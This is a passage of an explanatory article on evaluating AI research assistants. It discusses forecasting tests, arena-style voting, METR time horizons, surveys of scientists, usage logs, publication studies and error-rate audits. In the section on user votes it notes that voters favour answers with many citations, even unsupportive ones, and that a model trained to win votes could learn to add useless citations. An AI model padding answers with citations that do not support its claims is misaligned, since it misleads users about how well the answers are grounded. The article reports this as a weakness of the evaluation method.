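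Even a contamination-free forecasting test measures only part of research. It covers weighing evidence and assigning a probability, but not designing a study, carrying it out or noticing when it has gone wrong. A forecast can also be right for poor reasons. When a model reviewed the successful runs in *Proof of Time*, it marked 43% of them as lucky or guesswork.

Another problem with forecasting the direction of research is that vague predictions come true more often. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models propose five ideas for each topic and checked whether later papers pursued them. When both models used the same method of summarising past work, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had at least one success in 94.9% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the larger GPT-4.1. The smaller model is probably not the better researcher.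 The Qwen2.5 models' ideas were also broader, though it is unclear how much of the lead came from this.

### Votes by users

On SciArena, a platform that opened in 2025, researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and vote for the better one. Platforms of this kind turn the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, the chance that model A's answer beats model B's is

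$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time. The rating carries no information about whether either answer was correct.

Users bring their own questions, which keeps the test fresh and realistic. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a mistake unless they open the sources.

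People who vote on which assistant gave the better answer have to rely on how trustworthy each answer looks. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 12,000 votes on models with web search, found that people preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. A developer who trained a model to win such votes could teach it to add useless citations. Platforms could require voters to open a few sources before choosing, but fewer people would take part. Votes are most useful for qualities that readers can judge for themselves, such as clarity and whether the answer addresses their question.

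### Measuring the effect on people's work

Time horizons express test results in units of human labour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, first estimates how long an expert needs for each task. For each agent, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from that time. One way to write such a curve is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

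Here *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the agent succeeds half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour. Horizons measure how long the tasks take a human, and the model may finish much sooner.

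METR's time horizon estimates depend heavily on which tasks it includes. Its March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, calls this the most important source of uncertainty. Time horizons also don't measure whether AI helps people get more done, which requires a study of people at work.

A survey is the easiest such study to run. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported spending substantial time checking AI output. Saving time on analysis may produce little extra science if a laboratory can't run more experiments.

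People can also misjudge how much time they save. In a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are well out of date, so the slowdown may no longer apply. The gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason not to use surveys to measure time saved.

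Usage logs avoid some of this problem because they record behaviour. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. They may have checked the responses to their other requests elsewhere. All three authors work for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor.

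Published papers are a more direct measure of output. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify research that drew on AI, rather than relying on scientists' own accounts. They linked AI to greater impact for individual scientists and a narrower focus for science as a whole. However, comparing papers can't fully rule out that scientists who adopt AI early would have been more successful anyway. To measure the effect of one assistant, a study would have to assign access at random and compare finished, checked work.

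### When the methods disagree

Claude Opus 4.8's performance varied with the evaluation method. It scored 80.4% or 58.8% on *DRACO*, depending on the grader, but in the NeurIPS projects the original researchers rejected both of its papers. These results are compatible because a *DRACO* request describes the report the user wants, whereas the NeurIPS projects required the agent to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to start again.

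In METR's November update, models similarly did very well on long tasks with checkable answers. But when METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. A likely reason for the difference is that developers can train models on millions of coding and maths problems that a program marks automatically, but no such program exists for research ideas.

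Time horizons also differ from what companies measure on their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do on real research. That may be partly right, because real work is messier than a test task. But some of the gap could come from the extrapolation, because these horizons were estimated from a general index of capability, not measured by METR on those models.

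Studies of how researchers use AI can also give much more favorable results than tests of AI doing research independently. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Even setting aside the difference in models, this is consistent with the failed NeurIPS projects, because researchers at Anthropic can choose the direction and discard bad results while AI does much of the work in between.

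Outsiders have little chance to check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Which methods to combine

Someone choosing a product can use recent post-cutoff benchmarks to shortlist two or three. The scores should come from the products themselves, not just from their underlying models. Staff can then run a small version of the NeurIPS test, in which they give each product 10 to 20 questions that they have answered but not published, and grade the reports without knowing which product wrote them. Finally, they randomly assign real tasks to be done with or without the leading product, and record the time until a person has checked and accepted the result. Users' votes can help decide between products that do equally well.

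Tracking progress requires methods that stay comparable from year to year. New editions of a post-cutoff benchmark, with older models rerun on each, can show changes on well-defined research tasks, and time horizons can show the longer trend. Neither method measures judgement well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to verify. A few projects a year with unpublished questions would partly fill that gap, provided the budget and the reviewers' instructions stay the same.

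Deciding whether to rely on an assistant without checking its work is much harder, because the rate of serious errors matters more than the average score. Under the time-horizon formula, if *k* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success has one of under seven hours at 80% and about 16 minutes at 99%. The real curve may have a different slope, and few tests have enough tasks to measure it near 99%.

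The best evidence is an audit of the exact kind of work that people want to stop checking. Specialists draw a random sample of finished reports and look for serious errors. If they find none in *n* independent reports, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With 25 clean reports, the rate could still be as high as 11%. Lowering that upper limit below 1% takes about 300 clean reports. A new model, harness or kind of question requires a new audit.

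Few organisations can afford 300 specialist reviews for each kind of task. It is usually cheaper to have the assistant produce work that people can check quickly, such as code with tests, or claims with the supporting passage quoted beside them.
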